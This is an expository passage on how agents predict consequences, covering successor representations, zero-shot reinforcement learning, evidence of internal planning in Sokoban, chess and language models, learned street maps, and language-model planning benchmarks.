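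The table can also lead to a wrong choice after a reward changes, because its predictions hold only for the policy the agent was following. Suppose the right passage has a side door to an empty room, which the agent has learned to walk past. Someone puts a treat worth 10 in that room, and the agent finds it after being placed in the passage. The row for the right turn still has zero predicted visits to the side room, so the treat adds 10 × 0 = 0 to the value of turning right, and the agent still turns left at the start. Psychologists call this policy revaluation, because the new reward changes what the agent should do further along the route.

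An agent that also has a one-step model or memories of individual moves can repair the table by replaying moves from the start while it rests. Momennejad and colleagues discuss this as one way a brain might combine the two kinds of knowledge.

### What people do after each kind of change

In Momennejad and colleagues' first experiment, 58 people played 20 games with sequences of images. The rewards changed places in eight games, the final images changed places in another eight, and nothing changed in the other four. The researchers measured how much each person's preference between the two opening images shifted.

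People's preferences shifted most after a change in rewards, less after a change in transitions, and hardly at all when nothing changed. Full replanning predicts equal shifts after both kinds of change, while a successor representation alone predicts no shift after a change in transitions. A weighted mixture of replanning and a successor representation fitted the results. People also took longer to answer after a change in transitions, which is consistent with extra planning.

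The second experiment tested whether people adapt less well to new transitions than to new rewards simply because new transitions are harder to learn. It added policy revaluation, in which only a reward changes. Its 88 participants moved through the rooms of a castle. The odds that they switched their first choice were about 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and about 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. Difficulty learning transitions can't explain the gap between reward and policy revaluation, because neither changes the transitions.

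*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger sample, 520 people online, and its results complicate this. The group most similar to the earlier participants was 130 low-risk drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for cash. They adapted well to new rewards, but after a change in transitions they switched routes no more often than when they had no reason to switch. This gap between reward and transition revaluation was larger than in the 2017 study. But they handled policy revaluation just as well as reward revaluation, which a standard successor representation does not predict.

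Musial and colleagues considered two explanations after seeing the data. People may store the visits they would expect from wandering at random, which gives every room some weight. Or they may plan with a model whose transitions they update more slowly than its rewards, which is close to the sceptic's explanation. The first explanation fitted somewhat better. People also answered faster after a change in transitions, which is the reverse of the 2017 result and hard to reconcile with extra planning. Musial and colleagues favour the first explanation but accept that they can't rule out the second from their data. Neither study supports the idea that people replan from scratch after every change. How people would learn these expected visits is also unsettled, according to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, although researchers have often assumed a one-step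 rule like the one above.

### Features and a library of policies

A robot with a camera has far too many states for a table. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of states with a short list of features, φ, that matter for reward. In the maze, φ could record whether the agent has just reached cheese or water. The reward is then φ · w, where the weights w = (4, 2) say what each feature is worth. For each policy π, the agent learns the discounted total of each feature that it can expect:

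ψ(s, a) = E[ φ + γ · ψ(s′, π(s′)) ]

The value of an action under that policy is ψ(s, a) · w. When the rewards change, the agent needs only the new w, which it can be given or can estimate from examples of the new rewards.

These values still describe old policies. To get a better policy for the new reward, the agent stores ψ for several policies and applies generalised policy improvement:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

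In each state, the agent considers every action followed by every stored policy, and takes the first action of the best combination. Suppose it must pass through two junctions, and both doors at the first lead to the second. One stored policy always goes left and the other always goes right. If there is a coin behind the left door at the first junction and another behind the right door at the second, each policy alone would collect one coin. Going left and then following the "always right" policy would collect both, so the agent goes left, then right.

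Barreto and colleagues prove that if every stored value is accurate to within ε, the new policy satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

So with accurate values, it is at least as good as every stored policy. Compared with the best possible policy for the new reward, its shortfall is at most

2 / (1 − γ) · ( φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε )

where φ_max is the greatest length of φ, and each wⱼ is a set of weights for which the agent has already stored an optimal policy. Suppose φ and w have a length of at most 1, the stored values are exact, and the nearest old task is 0.1 away. With γ = 0.9, the agent could lose up to 2 out of a maximum value of 10. The guarantee quickly becomes useless for rewards unlike any it has trained on.

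The method also considers only one free action before a stored policy takes over. If reaching a prize requires two turns in a row that no stored policy takes, the agent won't account for the prize until it happens to make the first turn. The treat in the side room is such a case, unless a stored policy already goes through the side door.

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a four-room environment, where the rewards for three types of object changed 250 times. The agent's average return was more than double that of a method that reused old policies without successor features, and that method's return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning. They then trained a simulated arm to reach four of twelve targets, and its performance on the other eight improved too. However, the features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the researchers had told the agent in advance what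 might matter. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly.

### Sampling a distant state in one step

Another way to avoid a table is to generate examples of future states. *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) introduced the γ-model, a network that takes a state and an action and produces one state that the agent might reach under its policy. The state lies n steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹, so with γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps ahead on average. The factory agent's model always skips 300 steps, whereas a γ-model samples every distance in proportion to its discount weight. To estimate a value, the agent averages the reward over many samples and divides by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99,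 an average reward of 0.03 gives a value of 3.

During training, the target is the real next state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a sample from the model's own prediction of what follows that state. Because the model learns from its own predictions, errors can build up during training instead of over a long rollout. Janner, Mordatch and Levine describe the trade-off between these two kinds of error buildup as inescapable.

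### A policy for a reward given after training

Researchers call an agent zero-shot if it learns about an environment without rewards and can then pursue any reward it is given, "without any further planning or learning", as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it. Forward-backward representations are one of the main methods. They train a whole family of policies, each labelled by a list of numbers z, and approximate the expected visits under each policy as a product:

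M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

F summarises where policy z goes after the action, B summarises the state that it might reach, and ρ is how common that state is in the training data. Given a new reward, the agent computes its code and acts on it:

z = E[ r(s) · B(s) ], π(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z) · z

Suppose half the data in the one-turn maze comes from each room, with B = (1, 0) for cheese and (0, 1) for water. The original rewards give z = (2, 1). F is (2, 0) for the left turn and (0, 2) for the right, so left scores 4 and right scores 2. After the cheese goes stale, z becomes (0.5, 1). With the same F, left now scores 1 and right scores 2, so the agent turns right.

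In larger environments F changes with z, because different rewards call for different routes. This lets the agent reach the treat in the side room, provided training has produced a policy that goes there. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) restates a theorem by Touati and Ollivier that if the product is exact and every policy is optimal for its own code, the agent gets an optimal policy for any bounded reward. In practice z is short, so different rewards can share a code and get the same policy. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that learning from a fixed log can also produce errors about actions the log doesn't cover.

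Such an agent may have rehearsed the change. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the training only "pseudo reward-free", because the agent practises on sampled codes that stand for possible rewards. It has therefore prepared for a wide range of rewards without seeing the particular one it will face.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) reported in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that, on a standard set of tasks, forward-backward agents given a good log of experience reached 85 per cent of the performance of agents trained on each reward separately. A simulated humanoid is much harder to control. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Meta Motivo to control one, using 30 million steps of practice and 29 hours of recorded human movement. A second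 network pushed the agent's policies towards movements like those in the recordings.

The researchers then gave it 45 rewards for various movements and compared it with other methods:

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Model-free agent retrained for each reward | 249.7 |
| Larger version of Meta Motivo | 179.9 |
| Planner with the true simulator | 178.5 |
| Meta Motivo | 151.7 |
| Diffuser, a planner with a learned model | 85.3 |

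Meta Motivo averaged 61 per cent of the retrained agent's score on each task, and the larger version averaged 72 per cent. Human raters judged that Meta Motivo and the retrained agent solved the tasks about equally often, so the scores may exaggerate the difference in ability. Meta Motivo needed about 12 seconds to process a new reward and complete a 300-step episode, while the planner with the true simulator took at least 30 minutes. With a learned model instead, the planner did poorly on every task. The planner with the true simulator had a 73 per cent success rate at reaching specified poses, compared with 48 per cent for Meta Motivo and 66 per cent for the larger version.

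These are good results for an agent that doesn't simulate anything when it acts, but the body and the physics never changed. Meta Motivo also senses only its own body, so it can't find its way around or handle objects. Tirinzoni and colleagues say harder tasks might require planning at test time or fast adaptation.

### Whether the store is a world model

The successor representation predicts the total of all later visits under one policy and not what follows a single action, yet an exact table also contains the one-step probabilities. Since M = (I − γT)⁻¹, an observer can recover them:

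T = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

If the table has a row for every action, a similar calculation gives each action's result. An agent with a complete and accurate table therefore has an implicit world model, although it never needs to do this calculation. The rows must also be consistent with each other. If the doors swap and the agent corrects the rows for the passages but not those for the turns, the calculation gives a probability of −1 that a left turn leads straight to the water.

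Compressed versions may not contain a world model. Successor features that count only cheese and water carry no information about which passage the agent took, so no calculation could recover the layout from them.

Momennejad and colleagues call the successor representation "a sort of world model" that simulates the future in the aggregate. That description is fair if a world model doesn't have to replay the future step by step. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023) presents it as an advantage that a γ-model discards information a step-by-step rollout would keep. But a state sampled from a γ-model comes without the path that led to it, so the agent can't use it to check whether a door on the way is still open. When a door moves, an agent with a one-step model corrects the entry for that door, while an agent with a successor representation must correct the row for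 every state from which its path used to go through the door.

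## Planning inside networks that were given no model

A network trained with a model-free method might still learn to predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to choose what to do. Richens and colleagues proved that one can recover a model of the environment from the choices of a sufficiently general agent, but they did not prove that the agent uses such a model to plan.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which has memory that carries over between steps, to solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They argued that it planned, citing its ability to learn from relatively little data, cope with different numbers of boxes and solve more levels when given extra time before its first move. But a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Researchers have since looked for plans in the network's activations, the numbers it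 computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action.

### Reading a plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and uses them to guide its actions. They looked for plans they could read from the activations, checked whether the plans improved with extra computation, and edited the plans to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

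Researchers read a plan by training a probe, a very simple model that predicts something from the activations. Suppose the activations for one square of a board are (0.9, 0.1). A probe multiplies them by the weights (2, 0) to score "a box will go right from here" and by (0, 2) to score "no box will leave here". The scores are 1.8 and 0.2, so the probe predicts a push to the right. Researchers can edit the plan by adding the weights for "no box will leave here" to the activations. The activations become (0.9, 2.1) and the scores become 1.8 and 4.2, so the probe predicts no push. If the agent uses this information, it should change its route.

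A successful probe isn't enough to show that a network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, although the model has nothing to plan. Editing shows that a network uses the information, but the edit must concern more than the next action, because any network has some signal for its next action. Extra computation could also help a network that only needs more time to recognise a pattern. The case for planning is therefore strongest when all three kinds of evidence agree.

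### The Sokoban agent

Sokoban suits this research because one badly placed box can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied an agent built on Guez and colleagues' DRC architecture, playing on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. The agent runs through all three layers three times before each move.

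The researchers guessed that the agent would plan square by square, and they trained probes for two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either can also be "never". Nobody can label the squares correctly until the episode ends, because the labels depend on what the agent goes on to do.

The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input barely helped, so the agent seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on hard levels with another DRC agent. The probes scored 86.4 for the direction of boxes and 72.3 for the direction of the agent on F1, a measure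 that penalises both missed moves and false alarms and reaches 100 for perfect predictions. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

Bush and colleagues then followed the plans as they formed. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, which resembles a parallel bidirectional search. In some levels the agent first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one or sent the box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, giving it 15 more passes through its layers, the accuracy of the decoded plans, averaged over 1,000 episodes, rose steadily. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples like the blocked route.

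For the editing test, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as "never" and to point the agent, or a box, towards the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size using random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent took the long route | With random edits | Box took the long route | With random edits |
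|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for boxes in the third layer are especially persuasive, because random edits almost never worked there. The levels were simple and handmade, but Taufeeque and colleagues got similar results on hard ones. When they tried to redirect a box in all three alternative directions, at least one attempt worked 82.5 per cent of the time. A single attempt worked 49.3 per cent of the time, partly because the agent resisted pushes that would have got a box stuck.

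### Time to think

Taufeeque and colleagues report that waiting six steps at the start of a level raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 per cent, while waiting more than 16 steps lowered it slightly. Waiting helped mostly by preventing early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

The agent also gained time to plan by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. During these circles, its plan improved about 60 per cent faster per step than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles, which suggests that most of them served to give it time to plan. Bush and colleagues' agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same point in training as its plans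 became readable.

### How the network builds its routes

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the mechanism. They could read much of the plan without a probe. Each layer has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square. Many channels stand for a direction, so a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right.

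Suppose a box is several squares to the left of a target. The network first activates the "right" channel beside the box and beside the target. Small grids of weights, called kernels, then copy this activation one square further at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two ends meet. Other kernels extend routes around corners, but their weights are smaller, so routes continue straight where they can. Obstacles produce negative activations, and the same kernels pass these back along the route, erasing dead ends. If two routes compete for the same box, the more strongly activated one suppresses the other.

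To test this account, the researchers erased the information stored from the previous step in the 59 channels that carry routes. The success rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels. They also strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.4 to keep longer routes stable. The agent then solved a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls.

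The kernels contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push. The network learned this without being trained to predict states. Unlike MuZero and Dreamer, which produce rollouts, it builds a route from both ends and leaves out most other details of the future states along the way.

Whether this counts as search is less clear. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They found no value attached to each plan, and the benefit of waiting didn't track the amount of work a standard search algorithm would need. The later analysis did find competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them, but it doesn't add up rewards. It tends to select the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make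 the agent take the longer of two routes.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that searches ahead using a neural network. Its policy network can also choose moves without search, in a single pass, and playing this way it reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether this network looks ahead internally. The network is a less clear example of planning without a given model than the Sokoban agent, because networks in programs like Leela and AlphaZero learn to imitate moves found by search.

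The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move. They kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller version of it did not. They counted each side's turn as a separate move, so in a typical puzzle the player makes the first move, the opponent replies with the second, and the player exploits that reply with the third.

Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. To find out which ones matter, the researchers made a small change to a position, such as adding a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered position into Leela's processing of the original, one square at a time. In the tenth of its 15 layers, copying the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13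 per cent. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information reaches the first move. The network moves information between squares through components called attention heads, and one head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Blocking this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe could predict the third move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

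Leela may look further ahead than this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How much it looks ahead depends strongly on the position.

In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained another transformer to play chess without search, and Jenner and colleagues describe the strength of such networks as arguably close to that of a grandmaster. "Without search" means that the program around the network doesn't try out moves on a board. We can't tell from a high rating whether the network looks ahead internally, so this result doesn't prove that strong chess is possible without looking ahead. Leela's policy network, which is at least as strong as Ruoss and colleagues' model and also chooses a move in a single pass, does look ahead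 in some positions.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and could write a rhyming poem by improvising each line and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to work this way. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

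The researchers split the model's activations into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and added "green", the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. The rest of the line changed to suit the new ending. In 70 per cent of cases across 25 other poems, the model ended its line with a word the researchers had injected.

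This is good evidence that the model can choose a word in advance and write towards it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or their method may have missed the features.

Later studies of other models differ on how common this is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal among them. They took the average difference in activations between first lines with two different rhyme sounds and added it at one point near the end of a new first line. This changed the second line's rhyme and some of the words before it. They also took second lines that the models had written without intervention, removed the last word, and hid the first lines. The models still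 supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have helped to prepare for it.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard. In their view, a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the preceding text to fit it. They found such planning in Qwen-3 models on a simple task. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activated features for "accountant" and therefore wrote "an" instead of "a". The smallest models always wrote "a".

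Rhyming couplets gave a different result. When the rhyme features at the end of the first line were changed, the larger Qwen-3 models wrote the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent for the largest. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme did not lead to it more easily than the original words did. The models mostly began the second line with little planning. Near its end, they used the first line to determine the sound they needed.

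In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) help to explain the disagreement. They could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. When they replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in any other model, including a Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept using the last word of the first line instead.

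Maar and colleagues intervened at either the line break or the last word, whichever worked better for each model. Intervening at the last word is close to changing the word the model has to rhyme with, so it would also work on a model that finds its rhyme at the last moment. Their test with the hidden first lines is better evidence of planning, but it shows only that the earlier words help somewhat. The strict form of planning that Lindsey and colleagues describe therefore seems uncommon in the open models tested so far, although Hanna and Ameisen, and also Ma and Rui, found stronger signs of planning in larger models.

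### How much of the performance comes from planning

The distances in these studies vary a great deal, and so do the units.

| Network | How far ahead researchers found it looking | Evidence beyond familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent (DRC) | Box pushes about 50 steps ahead | Larger boards and extra boxes, but still Sokoban |
| Leela's policy network | The third move, and up to seven moves ahead in some positions | Chess only |
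| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The last word of the next line | Varied poems, in about half of those examined |
| Gemma-3-27B | A rhyme about 8 tokens ahead | No sign of it in general text |
| Qwen-3, 14 billion parameters | The noun after "a" or "an" | Short phrases in prose, when researchers steered it |

On general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guesses based on word frequencies. The Sokoban agent also succeeded only partly on larger boards. In their 2024 work, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the agent's output stage with probes so that it could play them. It then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a DRC agent trained on a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can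 learn to plan in a generic environment.

These findings are compatible with networks relying mostly on heuristics, which seems likely for chess. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were hard to solve by heuristics, and kept only 2.5 per cent of their original set, mainly because the weaker network could solve so many of the others. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors, or general preferences about which moves to play, can override Leela's look-ahead, so that the network works out a good continuation but plays something else.

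The case for heuristics is also strong for language models. A model can write many acceptable couplets by looking back for a word to rhyme with when it nears the end of a line. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways of improving their predictions, because planning is hard to learn.

The objection that these networks only use heuristics is weaker for Sokoban, where erasing the stored routes prevented the agent from solving many levels. Together, the kernels find routes through boards the agent has never seen, abandon blocked routes and control what the agent does many steps later, even though each kernel follows a simple local rule that could be called a heuristic.

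Bush and colleagues give examples in which the Sokoban agent changes its plan when walls appear or disappear during a level. This resembles transition revaluation, except that the agent can see the change. A change in reward would probably be harder. The network starts a route from anything that looks like a target, and none of its inputs could indicate that one target is now worthless, so it would presumably keep pushing boxes there until further training changed its weights. A successor representation has the opposite weakness, because it can adjust to new rewards but must relearn its predictions when transitions change.

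## What language-model agents predict before they act

Unlike the Sokoban agent, a language-model agent can read that a target has become worthless, because it receives its goal and the facts as text. It acts by writing commands, which other software carries out. The software then adds the results to the text the model reads before its next step.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight that reliably reaches Lisbon before noon on Tuesday. The agent has already run a search, so its text contains the request, the search command and three flights. One costs €80 and has a 35-minute connection in Madrid, another costs €95 but lands at 12:20, and a direct flight costs €120. Before acting, the model writes that the €95 flight lands too late, and that even a small delay on the €80 flight would mean a missed connection and an evening arrival. It then writes a command to reserve the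 direct flight. The airline's site returns a message that the flight is full, so the model runs a new search for flights on Monday night.

The agent only had to compare two times to reject the €95 flight, but rejecting the €80 flight required predicting what would follow from booking it. The agent did not predict that the full flight would be unavailable, and changed its plan only when it found out.

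### Three sources of flexibility

The agent can adapt to a new goal without retraining because the goal is part of its input. If the traveller adds that an evening arrival would be fine, the agent may choose a different flight. Dreamer 4 switches among its 20 tasks in much the same way, but a language model has trained on text about a far wider range of goals. The prompt can also include new facts, such as that the cheese is stale or that the doors have swapped, whereas a successor representation can adjust immediately only to the stale cheese. If the agent changes its choice when the prompt changes, that doesn't prove it predicted anything, since it may have been trained on similar requests.

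Written reasoning can add simulation when it describes, step by step, the state that each action would produce. Much reasoning does other things, such as recalling a rule or adding up prices. Even a written prediction may not determine the action. Researchers have found some plans in models' activations, so a model could choose a flight before writing its reasoning and then write reasons to match. One test would be to edit the predicted outcome in the text and see whether the action changes.

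The remaining source is feedback from the real environment, which the agent gets after it acts. An engineer can estimate how much each source contributes by removing it, for example by forbidding written reasoning or requiring a complete plan before the agent sees any results.

### When feedback can replace foresight

Suppose a program fails a test because one of its ten settings is wrong. An agent can switch one setting, run the test, and switch it back if the test still fails. If the agent tries the settings in random order, it will need 5.5 tests on average to find the wrong one, and it doesn't need to know what any setting does.

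Suppose an agent has to delete the one obsolete folder among ten, and the other nine hold the only copies of customer records. If it picks at random, it will destroy records nine times in ten, and learning of the mistake afterwards won't bring them back. The agent therefore has to know what a deletion will remove before it deletes anything.

The agent can still get much of that knowledge from feedback, by opening each folder first or by making a backup. Both steps are harmless and make most of the problem reversible. But the agent will take them only if it expects that a deletion could be permanent, which is a prediction about an action it has not taken. Feedback can replace foresight where errors show up quickly and are easy to undo. Elsewhere, the agent needs at least enough foresight to recognise the dangerous step.

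Feedback also lets an agent finish much longer tasks without looking further ahead. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Without corrections, it completes the task 0.6 per cent of the time. If it notices every error and can try each failed step once more, it fails at a given step only 0.25 per cent of the time and completes the task 78 per cent of the time.

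### A street map learned from taxi routes

When an agent does need foresight, its predictions have to be consistent with one another. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained the networks on routes through Manhattan, each consisting of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The networks were never given a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some were trained on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after street lengths were altered to imitate traffic, and some on random walks.

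Nearly every next turn the networks predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. But predicting legal turns is weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of Connect Four played on a board with 1,000 rows until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

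They therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same turns from then on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 on this test, and the one trained on random walks did best. The researchers also created detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid for each probability of a detour per turn.

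| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. They concluded that even this network was very far from recovering the true map.

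Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagree, having examined the activations of the random-walk network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They also edited the encoded position to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8 per cent when the edit used random intersections. A separate signal favours turns towards the destination.

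On this account, the network represents the street map well but sometimes misrepresents the taxi's position. Its codes for thousands of intersections overlap, and on unusual routes the signal for the true position weakens until the signal for a wrong intersection can replace it. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still far from its destination, which almost never occurs in training. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, success in their detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. That supports their explanation, although more than a quarter of the trips still failed.

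Their defence does not cover the network trained on shortest routes. By the same standard, they could read only 12.7 per cent of intersections from its activations, and it never passed their detour test. A network can therefore find excellent routes with a very poor internal map, as long as it stays on routes it knows. Similarly, MuZero's model was least accurate about actions that MuZero rarely chose.

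### Orbits and unfamiliar grids

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests what a network has learned by how it extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. The researchers trained a network on the movements of planets, then tested whether its force predictions tended to follow Newton's laws. If so, it should predict a quarter of the force on a planet twice as far from its star, even if its few examples covered no such distance. A network that had only learned to continue familiar orbits would have no basis for that prediction.

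The paper describes deficiencies of this kind, which Beckmann and colleagues count among the evidence that such networks transfer poorly between tasks with the same underlying structure. In the board game Othello, the paper finds that networks tend to rely on which next moves are legal, so they may treat two different boards alike if both allow the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network and think it is partly useful, because mistaking one intersection for another does no immediate harm if both allow the same turns. The mistake would still harm a plan that depends on where the next street leads.

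These networks trained on a single kind of data and could not explore. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests general-purpose models after letting them explore. In its framework, WorldTest, an agent interacts with an environment and then takes a separate test of what it has learned. AutumnBench applies this framework to 129 tasks in small grid worlds. An agent may have to fill in a hidden part of the final scene, plan how to reach a goal, or notice when the rules have changed, which it must do before it can adapt.

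The researchers tested 517 people and five leading models, and the models did worse. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how current models would compare.

### Planning with disguised words

PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models, gives the model no feedback. The model receives the rules, the starting state and the goal, and has to write the whole plan at once. The best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where a hand moves one block at a time. If block C sits on A and the goal is to put A on B, the plan must first move C off A. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a set of 600 such problems, each with three to five blocks.

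A model could solve some of these from memory, because people have written a great deal about stacking blocks. Researchers therefore disguise the words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, replaces "on" with "pred7" and "stack" with "act3" but keeps the rules that connect them. This does not affect conventional planning programs, which do not use the words' meanings.

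Older models depended heavily on that meaning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which uses problems from a 2023 planning competition, GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary tasks and none of the disguised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better. In four domains that it failed to recognise when disguised, it lost only a few of the tasks it had solved before, four in one domain and one in each of the others. It also wrote much more reasoning for disguised tasks, which suggests that it worked the problems out rather than recalling answers.

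Some models now score close to the maximum on PlanBench itself. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, without any planning software, averaged about 97 per cent over four sets of problems, two of them disguised. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 per cent, and its scores differed widely between the sets.

Changing the names used in a planning problem can still make some reasoning models fail more often. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) searched for the replacement names that lower success rates the most. On one task, o4-mini succeeded 60 per cent of the time with such names, and 98 per cent of the time when it was asked to translate them back into ordinary words. The model could evidently work out what the names stood for, but did not reliably do so unprompted. Names chosen this way also sharply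 lowered the scores of two other reasoning models, Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss-120b.

A valid Blocksworld plan shows that the model kept track of the state, at least well enough never to move a block from under another, but not that it compared alternative futures. Any Blocksworld problem can be solved without search by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, though the resulting plan may be longer than necessary.

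### Games without instructions

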